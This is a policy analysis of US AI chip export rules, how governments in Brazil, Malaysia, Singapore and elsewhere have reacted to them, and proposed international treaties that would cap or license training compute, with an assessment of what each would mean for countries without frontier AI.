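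Splitting work among sites helps an operator stay under the limit only if the sites are separate. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit covers "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as if they were one facility. It also applies if the customers change later, so an operator who fills a hall with American chips for local hospitals and then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company needs a licence for the change. Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will consider applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

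This limits whom a country's new data centre industry can serve. A Malaysian operator can still build as large as it likes if it gets licences for the chips, but it can't plan on a Chinese company as its main tenant without American approval. Governments also have to pay attention, because the bureau will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible penalties it lists include import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

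### Two orders of 5,000 chips for Brazil

Suppose a Brazilian company and the Brazilian subsidiary of an American company each order 5,000 H100s for a new site near São Paulo. Each order comes to about 79 million TPP.

| Step under the November 2026 rule | Brazilian company | US-owned company |
|---|---|---|
| Do the export controls cover the chips? | Yes, at 15,824 TPP each | Yes |
| Does the seller need a licence because the site is in Brazil? | Yes | No, but the seller must report the sale |
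| Must the parties check for owners and customers from embargoed countries? | Yes | Yes |
| How much compute can the site sell to Chinese companies without a further licence? | About 758 chips' worth, or 15% of the site | The same |
| What if the site exceeds that limit later? | The operator needs a licence | The operator needs a licence |

The orders differ only at the second step, which decides whether the Brazilian company can begin. It has to wait while officials in Washington consider its application, which they may refuse or approve with conditions. Its American-owned competitor can take delivery in the meantime. According to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, the monthly reports cover the equipment, its processing power, the quantity, the recipients and the other parties to the deal. Filing them is a burden, but it doesn't delay construction.

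The licence requirement depends on where the site is, and only American ownership removes it. A German company building in Brazil would also need a licence. A Brazilian company could order 5,000 chips for a data centre in Portugal without one, since Portugal is not on the list, but that does little for a government that wants the machines under Brazilian law.

Under the Diffusion Rule, the Brazilian order would have used a tenth of the country's allocation, and the bureau would have reviewed it with a presumption of approval. An American company with universal status would have needed no licence for its order, so the American buyer had an advantage in 2025 as well. But companies from the 18 partners could have had the same advantage, and a Brazilian company could have applied for national status.

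Public projects get no special treatment. Queiroz points to the supercomputer that Brazil's science ministry plans to build through the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing for about 1 billion reais. It may need thousands of advanced chips. If the winning bidder offers American chips, the government could have the money and a signed contract and still have to wait for US approval.

The rule does not cap the total number of chips in Brazil. American companies could install 50,000 chips there without a licence, and Brazilian developers could rent them. But the rule makes it harder for Brazilians to own chips, and ownership is part of what the country's national compute programme is meant to achieve. A count of the chips in Brazil might therefore show no effect.

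### Controls on models

Governments have also begun to restrict access to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of the same month disclaims any licensing requirement. A country that had relied on those models instead of its own would have had no say in either decision. More chips at home would not have helped it much, because the weights belong to Anthropic.

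China proposed controls of its own in October 2026. The draft list covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026), a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to offer it through a website or app. Technology that is already public through open-source releases is exempt, so an Indian company could keep adapting the Chinese open models it has already downloaded. A Chinese developer might have more trouble selling a future model privately to an Indian ministry. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

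### Are these safety rules?

Some of the bureau's aims for the Diffusion Rule overlap with those of AI safety laws. In the rule, the bureau warns that advanced models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. California's law also addresses weapons and cyberattacks. The bureau also says that national security requires the United States to "maintain technological leadership in the global AI industry". It welcomes the spread of AI to approved buyers, for instance to widen access to health care and improve climate modelling.

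The stated aim of American leadership matters most for the reading of the quotas as a capability cap. A foreign official who believed the quotas existed to keep the country behind the United States could cite the rule's own text, which makes American leadership an aim. That is not quite the same as aiming to hold Brazil or India back. The bureau's main worry about the middle group was theft and diversion to China, and giving a vetted company a route to 320,000 chips would make little sense in a plan to hold these countries back. But the quotas can leave a country behind whether or not that is their aim.

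The November rule has a narrower purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the administration's official term for AI and presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls through data centres in third countries. The rule itself cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. It is aimed at China and concerns Brazil only as a place chips might pass through.

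The evidence for that suspicion varies by country. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, and Johnson writes that some may have reached China. For Brazil, Queiroz notes that the department names no company and cites no specific case of diversion. The exemption for American companies has a plausible security reason, because a parent company in the United States can face prosecution there. But it also gives American companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets, and the security reason does not explain why a German or Japanese company should need a licence.

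Technological leadership can also justify looser controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened the way for case-by-case sales of H200s to China and called the change necessary for American leadership in AI. Brazilian buyers now need a licence for the same chip. Relaxing the rules for the country the bureau fears most would be odd if its main concern were the danger of the models trained on these chips.

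A buyer can avoid these restrictions by showing that the chips will not reach an embargoed country or, in the five listed countries, by having an American parent company. Testing its models more carefully would not exempt it. The American-owned site near São Paulo could train a dangerous model on its 5,000 chips without breaking the November rule, while the Brazilian company would need a licence even if it only wanted the chips to read medical scans. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models is closer to a safety measure because it concerned particular models, but it relied on the same export powers. China's commerce ministry says one aim of its draft list is to prevent misuse, and AsiaOne places the proposal in the context of rivalry with the United States.

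## How have governments reacted to chip export tiers?

Most governments have reacted to American chip limits by asking for better access to the chips, and several have tightened their own export checks to get it. Few ministers have said publicly that the limits will hold their countries back. Analysts and companies say so much more readily, but analysts don't negotiate treaties, and chip companies lose sales when Washington restricts exports. Official statements are better evidence of what a government thinks, and official acts are better still because they use up money or political goodwill.

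### The caps of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip sales to most countries, put ten EU members in its top group and left out the other 17, including Poland. On the day it came out, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the unequal treatment of allies and described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also objected, and Swiss officials raised the matter with Washington. Switzerland already had one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so governments that aren't latecomers can object to chip caps too.

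India was less vocal. In February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump promised in a joint statement to produce, by the end of the year, a plan for building large AI infrastructure of American origin in India. Joint statements rarely contain complaints, but this one does show that India wanted more American hardware.

Malaysia's government was also conciliatory. When the Trump administration decided to revisit the caps, the trade ministry welcomed the move and cited gains for supply chains, according to *MITI Welcomes Washington’s Review Of AI Chip Export Rules*, a report by the national news agency, Bernama. The ministry also thought that, if enforced, the limits could encourage local innovation and help the country reach its target of 3,000 smart factories by 2030, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Can Strengthen Local Technology*. The ministry expected data centres that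 handle online shopping, media and storage to carry on as before, but acknowledged that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle needed AI chips for the sites they were building in Malaysia. Because a trade ministry has to keep investors calm, its optimism is weak evidence that officials were unworried in private.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, bargained for access by offering to invest in the United States. In March 2025 the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years. When the Trump administration dropped the caps in May, both countries were about to announce chip deals.

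### The licence rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department announced licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil on 16 November 2026. The timing was awkward for Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, which is headquartered there, had allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

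Two Singaporean ministries responded the next morning that they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) quotes their main message, "We take our international reputation seriously". They also wanted to arrange "trusted access" to American chips for companies in Singapore. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that the ministries' statement mentioned the exemption for American-owned buyers. Xinhua quotes no objection to the exemption, and as China's state news agency it would have had little reason to leave one out.

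The United States then responded to Singapore fairly quickly. By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). A week later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore would help American officials check how companies used the chips, but was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) quotes him as wanting the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Meanwhile, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong could not confirm whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Singapore.

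Thailand responded similarly, though it had less at stake. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that Thailand was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a transit point for chips bound for China, and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment.

Malaysia had the most to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly $100 billion of investment in its data centres since 2021. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on selling computing services to third parties. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), once the ministry has the official details it will tell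 all 117 approved data centre projects to comply, including those already running. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that Malaysian business leaders and economists asked the government for guidance and support for affected companies rather than asking it to fight the rule.

Brazil's government was still assessing the impact the day after the announcement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The science ministry's planned supercomputer is one of the projects at risk. According to Queiroz, the rule exposes a contradiction in Brazil's policy of technological sovereignty, since the country wants its own AI capacity but must build it with chips whose sale another government can block.

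| Date | Government | Official words or position | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | European Commission | "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" | Unequal treatment |
| 17 November 2026 | Singapore | "We take our international reputation seriously" | Damaged reputation |
| 17 November 2026 | Thailand | "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment" | Damaged reputation, by implication |
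| November 2026 | Indonesia | "seeking industry input on its potential impact on operations and investment" | Lost investment |
| 18 November 2026 | Malaysia | Asked what the licences require and whom operators may serve | None stated; its questions concern investment |
| 17 November 2026 | Brazil | Assessing the impact | None yet |

### Who called it a ceiling

In these official reactions, no government complains that a limit will cap what a country can become, which is the complaint that matters most for compute thresholds. The Brazilian economist Igor Lucena of the Getulio Vargas Foundation does make it in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (Galão, 2026), where he argues that without top chips Brazil can build only AI of low and medium complexity. He thought the rule might prove one of the harshest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil.

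Lucena also thought Washington was punishing Brazil for regulating big technology companies and criticising the Trump administration. The Commerce Department's stated reason, diversion of chips to China, fits the list better, since four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where the Megaspeed allegations centre. But no Brazilian case has been named, so Lucena could still be right. The claim that Brazil can only build simpler AI assumes that Washington will often refuse licences, since Brazil could buy thousands of chips with approval. Nobody yet knows how often officials will refuse.

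Brazilian companies complained of unequal treatment. According to *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026), the software industry association ABES warned that the rule could raise costs, hinder investment in AI and put Brazilian firms at a disadvantage to American ones. It urged the government and industry to approach Washington together. ABES represents firms that compete with the exempt American companies, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the disadvantage is real and follows directly from the rule.

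Brazil's government might yet adopt either complaint, but it has many other disputes with Washington, which will make its motives hard to separate. *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) lists the chip rule among several disputes in a single week. Brazil asked the World Trade Organization to investigate new American tariffs. Trump said he had told the Philippines to stop importing Brazilian food. He also threatened to tax American companies that insist on building data centres abroad, which could cost Brazil more than the chip rule, because the rule exempts American-owned sites.

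Brazil was ready to go to the WTO, so it was not too afraid of Washington to complain. In the same days it held back on chips, perhaps because it needed time to study a week-old rule, or because tariffs hurt more voters.

### Tighter checks at home

Malaysia went furthest in changing its own law. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Under the same provision, companies must give 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that someone will misuse an item, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) reports that the move followed news that Washington planned to restrict shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. In March, a Singaporean minister had already said that servers with Nvidia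 chips might have gone on from Malaysia to another destination.

Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the directive largely copies the categories in the US export regulations, including their thresholds for total processing performance (TPP). It exempts a chip below 4,800 TPP if the maker did not design or market it for data centres. Malaysia uses these thresholds only to decide which chips need a permit to leave the country, not to limit what Malaysian companies may train.

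Malaysia notified the scheme to the World Trade Organization in July 2026, and WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists it as in force. Licensing is "non-automatic", so officials can refuse an application. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the investment minister, presented strict controls as part of an "AI sovereignty policy". The government saw sovereignty as being trusted enough to buy from abroad, and Bernama reported the minister's argument that combining controls with local development would give companies in Malaysia "open and comprehensive access to international AI chips".

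Other governments relied on the police and customs. Indonesian officials raided the local office of a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026, in an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found server racks without the chips. Malaysia began customs checks on possible re-exports three days before the November rule came out. Singapore opened its own investigation. Its home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

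None of this kept Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore off the list. A government in that position could conclude either that it had not cooperated enough or that cooperating does not help. All three first reacted by offering more cooperation, which suggests that they drew the former conclusion.

### Chip deals and Pax Silica

The Gulf states got the largest deals. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That same week Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati group G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

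A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so each authorisation was equivalent to more than 70,000 H100s. The abandoned caps would have given each country a basic allotment of about 50,000. Both governments therefore got much more computing power by negotiating individual deals, but they also accepted that Washington would decide on each deal and that a later administration could refuse the next one.

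In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Singapore signed at the launch, Qatar and the Emirates in January 2026, and India in February. The 2025 rule had placed all four outside its top tier. It would have capped India's chip imports, but India still signed about a year later, so any grievance over the caps was not strong enough to keep it out of an American-led group.

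However, Pax Silica is easy to sign because it is a political declaration with no compute threshold, and members accept no limit on their own training runs. Singapore is a member but still came under the licence rule of November 2026. India did not, but the Commerce Department selected countries by the risk of diversion, so India's omission may have had nothing to do with Pax Silica.

Some governments have also put money into chips of their own. Malaysia agreed in March 2025 to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said early in 2025 that India would develop its own AI processor within three to five years. Both countries had semiconductor programmes before the Diffusion Rule, so the rule can't have been the original reason for them, though it may have made them easier to defend at home.

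### Do limits push countries towards China?

In 2025, NVIDIA called the Biden administration's chip export rule misguided. Dataconomy's *Nvidia alerta novas regras de chips de IA podem prejudicar a vantagem* (2025) reports the company's argument that the limits would endanger progress worldwide and weaken American leadership. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, and strongly implied that he meant China. Both companies stood to lose business under the caps. Their forecasts could still be right, but countries' actual purchases are a better test.

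Chip purchases so far give little support to the companies' prediction that export limits would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. G42 used Chinese hardware, but its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in late 2023 that the group would phase it out to keep its American partners. The pressure moved G42 away from Chinese hardware because Washington was willing to supply the company with American chips. If the Commerce Department had refused the licences, G42 might well have gone back to Huawei.

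In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026, but withdrew the remarks a day later. A few days before the announcement, the Trump administration had abandoned the caps, and the Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere might break American export rules. A buyer who turned to Huawei therefore risked trouble with its American suppliers. Huawei also had few chips to spare. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that it could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China.

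Brazil is the clearest case of a latecomer buying Chinese technology. In August 2026 its government announced 2.3 billion reais of AI investments, including 1.3 billion for a supercomputing project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek. Ayres, reporting for Reuters, writes that the Rio machines will mainly be used to develop large language models. Another billion reais will pay for a supercomputer that any supplier may bid for. Ayres describes the split as an effort to manage relations with both China and the United States.

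The Huawei project came three months before the licence rule, so the rule can't have caused it. Brazilian buyers could still import any number of American chips without a licence, though Brazilian officials may have worried about future limits. They also had reasons to choose Huawei that were unrelated to the limits. The government promised that the project would bring technology transfer, research partnerships, training and "a sovereign software stack", according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026).

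The Gulf states and Brazil therefore fit poorly with the companies' argument that restrictions lead countries to Chinese hardware. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia had faced licence requirements for years, yet they signed up for American chips on a huge scale. Brazil faced none and gave more than half of its new money to a project with Chinese companies. Two cases prove little, and politics explains much of both. The November rule could change Brazil's calculation, because the Huawei machine needs no American licence and the open tender might need one. The rule took effect too recently for any change in orders to show.

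Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. Governments with good access to American chips use these models too. In November 2025, a year before the licence rule, Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its regional language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In the Emirates, a state-funded university and G42 built their K2 Think model on Qwen and ran it on American chips made by Cerebras. Both projects chose Qwen because it was free, strong and open to modification, not because they lacked hardware.

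Limits seem to matter where they are nearly total. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had more than 40% of the market in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American AI services are mostly unavailable. It also found DeepSeek much more popular in Africa than in most other regions, and pointed to free access and promotion through partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Most African countries were in the same tier as India under the 2025 rule, so price and marketing probably explain more of DeepSeek's popularity there than chip limits do.

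### Why the complaints may be muted

A country that needs American licences has good reason to keep its anger private. Johari must reassure investors in 117 data centre projects, some half built, whose chip orders American officials will review one by one. The EU, which has a larger market and more influence in Washington, complained openly in 2025. The mild statements from Malaysia and Thailand are therefore weak evidence that nobody there sees the rule as a ceiling. Malaysia also copied the American thresholds more closely than it had to, which is stronger evidence, though fear of losing access could explain that too.

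In 2025, American companies had an incentive to emphasise backlash abroad because it was one of their best arguments against the caps. In the five countries on the 2026 list, cloud companies such as Microsoft have less reason to make that argument, because American-owned buyers are exempt and the licence requirement mainly burdens their local competitors. Chipmakers still lose sales if those competitors buy less. The value of backlash warnings as evidence depends partly on who benefits from them.

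Singapore is a small test of whether resentment over chips spreads to safety rules. On 17 November, the day after the licence rule came out, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke at a conference in San Francisco and compared AI with aviation, where manufacturers, airlines and international bodies share responsibility for safety. Ng reports that Teo wanted a "coalition of the willing" to start on practical measures and cited a recent call by Singapore, Norway and Finland for work on reporting safety incidents. Singapore was therefore still asking for shared AI rules just after losing unrestricted access to American chips. However, incident reporting does not limit anyone's compute, and Singapore might be much less keen on a rule that did.

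## What do licensing and cap proposals ask of a country without frontier AI?

Licensing and cap proposals would ask far more of a country without frontier AI than any law now in force. Under the strictest draft, the country would have to open any cluster of more than 16 H100s to foreign inspectors, and no company there could train a model as large as those American and Chinese laboratories already use. Other drafts apply their bans only above thresholds that few countries would reach for years. Researchers and campaigners wrote all of these drafts, and no government has adopted one. They are still the closest thing to a compute treaty available today.

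### Where the lines would fall

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal only with checking compliance and set no compute threshold. Of the other four, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty, sets the lowest threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. Two books of policy proposals published in 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, set the highest thresholds for a ban.

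| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Permission or monitoring for runs above | Ban on clusters above | Permission or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
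| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

For the last two proposals, the table converts cluster speeds into chips by assuming that each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second. The 10^25 figure in the second row is uncertain because Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues, in discussing thresholds, mention it as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite.

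The highest proposed training ban is a thousand times the lowest. A country with 10,000 H100s would have to run them continuously for about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a ban at that level would not affect its plans. Limits on clusters would matter sooner. India's planned 8-exaflop supercomputer would need a licence under both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* would ban any machine more than a quarter larger. American companies would lose far more under the same limit, because they already run clusters many times that size.

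### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think that may take decades, and they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

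The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.

Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. They chose 16 because that many chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

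A limit this low can only work with inspectors inside the country. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can identify a site of about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features outside. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, more actors can break the agreement and enforcement gets harder. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not the objections governments might raise on grounds of sovereignty.

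A latecomer may give up more under the research rules than under the training ban. The draft restricts work on training methods that need much less compute, on more efficient AI chips and on better ways of making them. A technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. India's plan for its own AI processor and Malaysia's chip design agreement with Arm would both come under these rules. A member would also need approval from both the United States and China to buy chipmaking equipment.

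In return, members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. On paper, these are better terms than Brazil has under the American licence rule of November 2026. Members could also do unrestricted research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, and the technical body could approve larger runs for purposes it considers safe. The United States and China would pay the regular budget. An appendix on reaching the full treaty in stages adds a fund of shared resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without a fully independent programme. But members could use one another's models only with the owner's consent.

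The two leading powers would also control the thresholds. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the head of that body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could submit recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues leave room for more council members but expect them to be states with significant power or leverage over AI, which few late-developing states have.

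A country that stayed out would still face the limits. The draft reserves large AI clusters for members, and "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties". Exporters would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. If an outsider appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The draft treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could not defend a large national language model by explaining its purpose.

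A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit. A country that had bought most of its chips as a member would therefore lose them if it left.

### What 1,000 H100s could still do

If a government that had bought 1,000 H100s for its universities and a national AI company joined this treaty, the chips would have to go into a declared facility. Running at 40% of their rated speed, as assumed earlier for training times, all 1,000 chips together would take about 29 days to reach the amount of training compute that the treaty bans.

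| Use of the cluster | Compute | Time on all 1,000 chips | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | No limit on the total | All year | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Small training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | 7 hours | Allowed without approval |
| Adapting an existing model | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Up to 3 days | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Up to 29 days | Needs American and Chinese approval |
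| Repeating Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 110 days | Banned |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with chips using 8-bit numbers and running at half their rated speed. The cluster would then reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

The country could still do most of what latecomers have done so far. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, and a year on the cluster would allow a dozen such runs. Adapting an open model to a national language would usually fit under the limit of 10^23 FLOP, and Brazil's first Sabiá models would have been well below it.

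The ban would affect ambitions more than current work. The Emirates could not train another model on the scale of Falcon 180B, which it released in 2023. It could not make up for the limit with better algorithms either, because research that sharply reduced the compute needed for a given ability would probably be restricted. A larger cluster would let it serve more users but not train a larger model.

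Even permitted training runs would weaken a state's control over its data. A health ministry that wanted to train a medium-sized model on patient records would have to let the technical body's staff inspect them. The draft requires protections against copying and disclosure, but it also requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Many national AI programmes exist partly to keep such data under domestic control.

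### Chips for countries that regulate

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries would pass safety rules for frontier AI, and an international agency would check them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

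The agreement would not ban training above any particular number of FLOP. Belfield expects domestic safety rules to use a threshold of about 10^26 FLOP and to raise it over time so that it covers only a few frontier models. A late-developing state would have to pass a law, track its chips and accept monitoring. In return, it could import large numbers of chips, and the agency would help members with skills and computing infrastructure. This is much closer to a safety rule than the American chip limits are, because a country like Brazil could gain access to chips by regulating well.

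Countries that did not take part would get no large supply of the newest chips, though exporters could reconsider if those countries complied later. Belfield concedes that critics might call the scheme arrogant and unfair, as they have called the NPT, and that the Emirates or Saudi Arabia "could chafe" at limits on their access. Belfield also argues that exporting countries would not want to supply an unregulated "compute haven", partly because it could undercut their own companies. A government denied chips on those grounds could reasonably conclude that the exporters were protecting their industry as well as the public.

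The states that make advanced chips and the key machinery for making them would have most of the power. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and thinks only a small group needs to take part actively. The international agency would shape the safety standards, and Belfield expects it to consist of American allies, without China. A compliant country would depend on the chip-making states indefinitely, because chips become outdated within years and it must keep buying new ones. Belfield also considers chips that stop working unless another party regularly renews an electronic certificate. Exporters could then switch off a national supercomputer after delivery, which they cannot do with today's export licences.

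### A pause built into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use such hardware to prevent training runs above a compute threshold anywhere in the world. Each chip would count its operations, and when it reached its quota it would shut down or slow down until a central authority renewed its licence. The authority could refuse if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. They think a version based on software updates could be ready within a year, while tamper-proof hardware would take several years.

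Two other quotas would affect latecomers more directly. Chipmaking countries would cap how many advanced chips their factories produce, and a global council would classify buyers and decide how many each could have. One model for the production caps is how American regulators limit the output of controlled medicines, based on expected legitimate need. If the council allocated chips the same way, it would tend to favour countries that already have an AI industry, since a country planning its first large data centre has little existing demand to show. But Al Ramiah and colleagues include "developmental considerations" among the factors that export limits should reflect, which a latecomer could use to ask for more chips.

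Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the council could meet under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. The choice would matter greatly to India and the Emirates, which belong only to the UN. An expert panel would lower the training threshold when better algorithms let a model reach a given ability with less compute. A latecomer could thus lose part of its allowance because of a discovery made elsewhere.

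Poorer countries would gain little. Those with weak regulators might get money or technical help to track chips, which would mainly help them enforce the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues admire the NPT for offering peaceful technology in exchange for restraint, and think a similar bargain could inspire AI policy, but they design the controls in far more detail than the bargain. They call the halt temporary, but the registry, licensing system and production quotas would still be useful to regulators after it ended. Governments could adjust the quotas for reasons including geopolitical stability.

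### One developer for everyone

In *Taking Control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a global cap on training compute and a multinational consortium for research on advanced AI. In a related paper that year, Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis describe the consortium in more detail. It would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits equitably.

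A latecomer would give up the right to train a frontier model at home, but so would the United States and China, whose companies would have to stop training above the cap. In exchange, the latecomer could hope for a share of frontier AI that it probably could not build alone. This is better than access at the discretion of a foreign company, provided the shares are real. Members would have to agree on who hosts the machines, who works on them and what counts as an equitable share. The consortium is also meant to be exclusive and highly secure, so a country with few AI specialists might have little influence inside it.

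Belfield separately suggests a project without broad membership, in which the United States and its allies would build frontier AI together. Belfield compares this with the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's financial contribution affects how early it gets the aircraft. A latecomer to such a project would be a customer, and would get access later than most others.

In a companion draft treaty, also from 2023, Miotti and Wasil leave governments to agree on the level of the cap and call for negotiations on an agency to enforce it. Outsiders would have no claim on the consortium's benefits, which go to members. The cap on everyone else has no obvious end, since members could continue frontier research inside the consortium for as long as they wanted.

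### Do equal limits freeze unequal positions?

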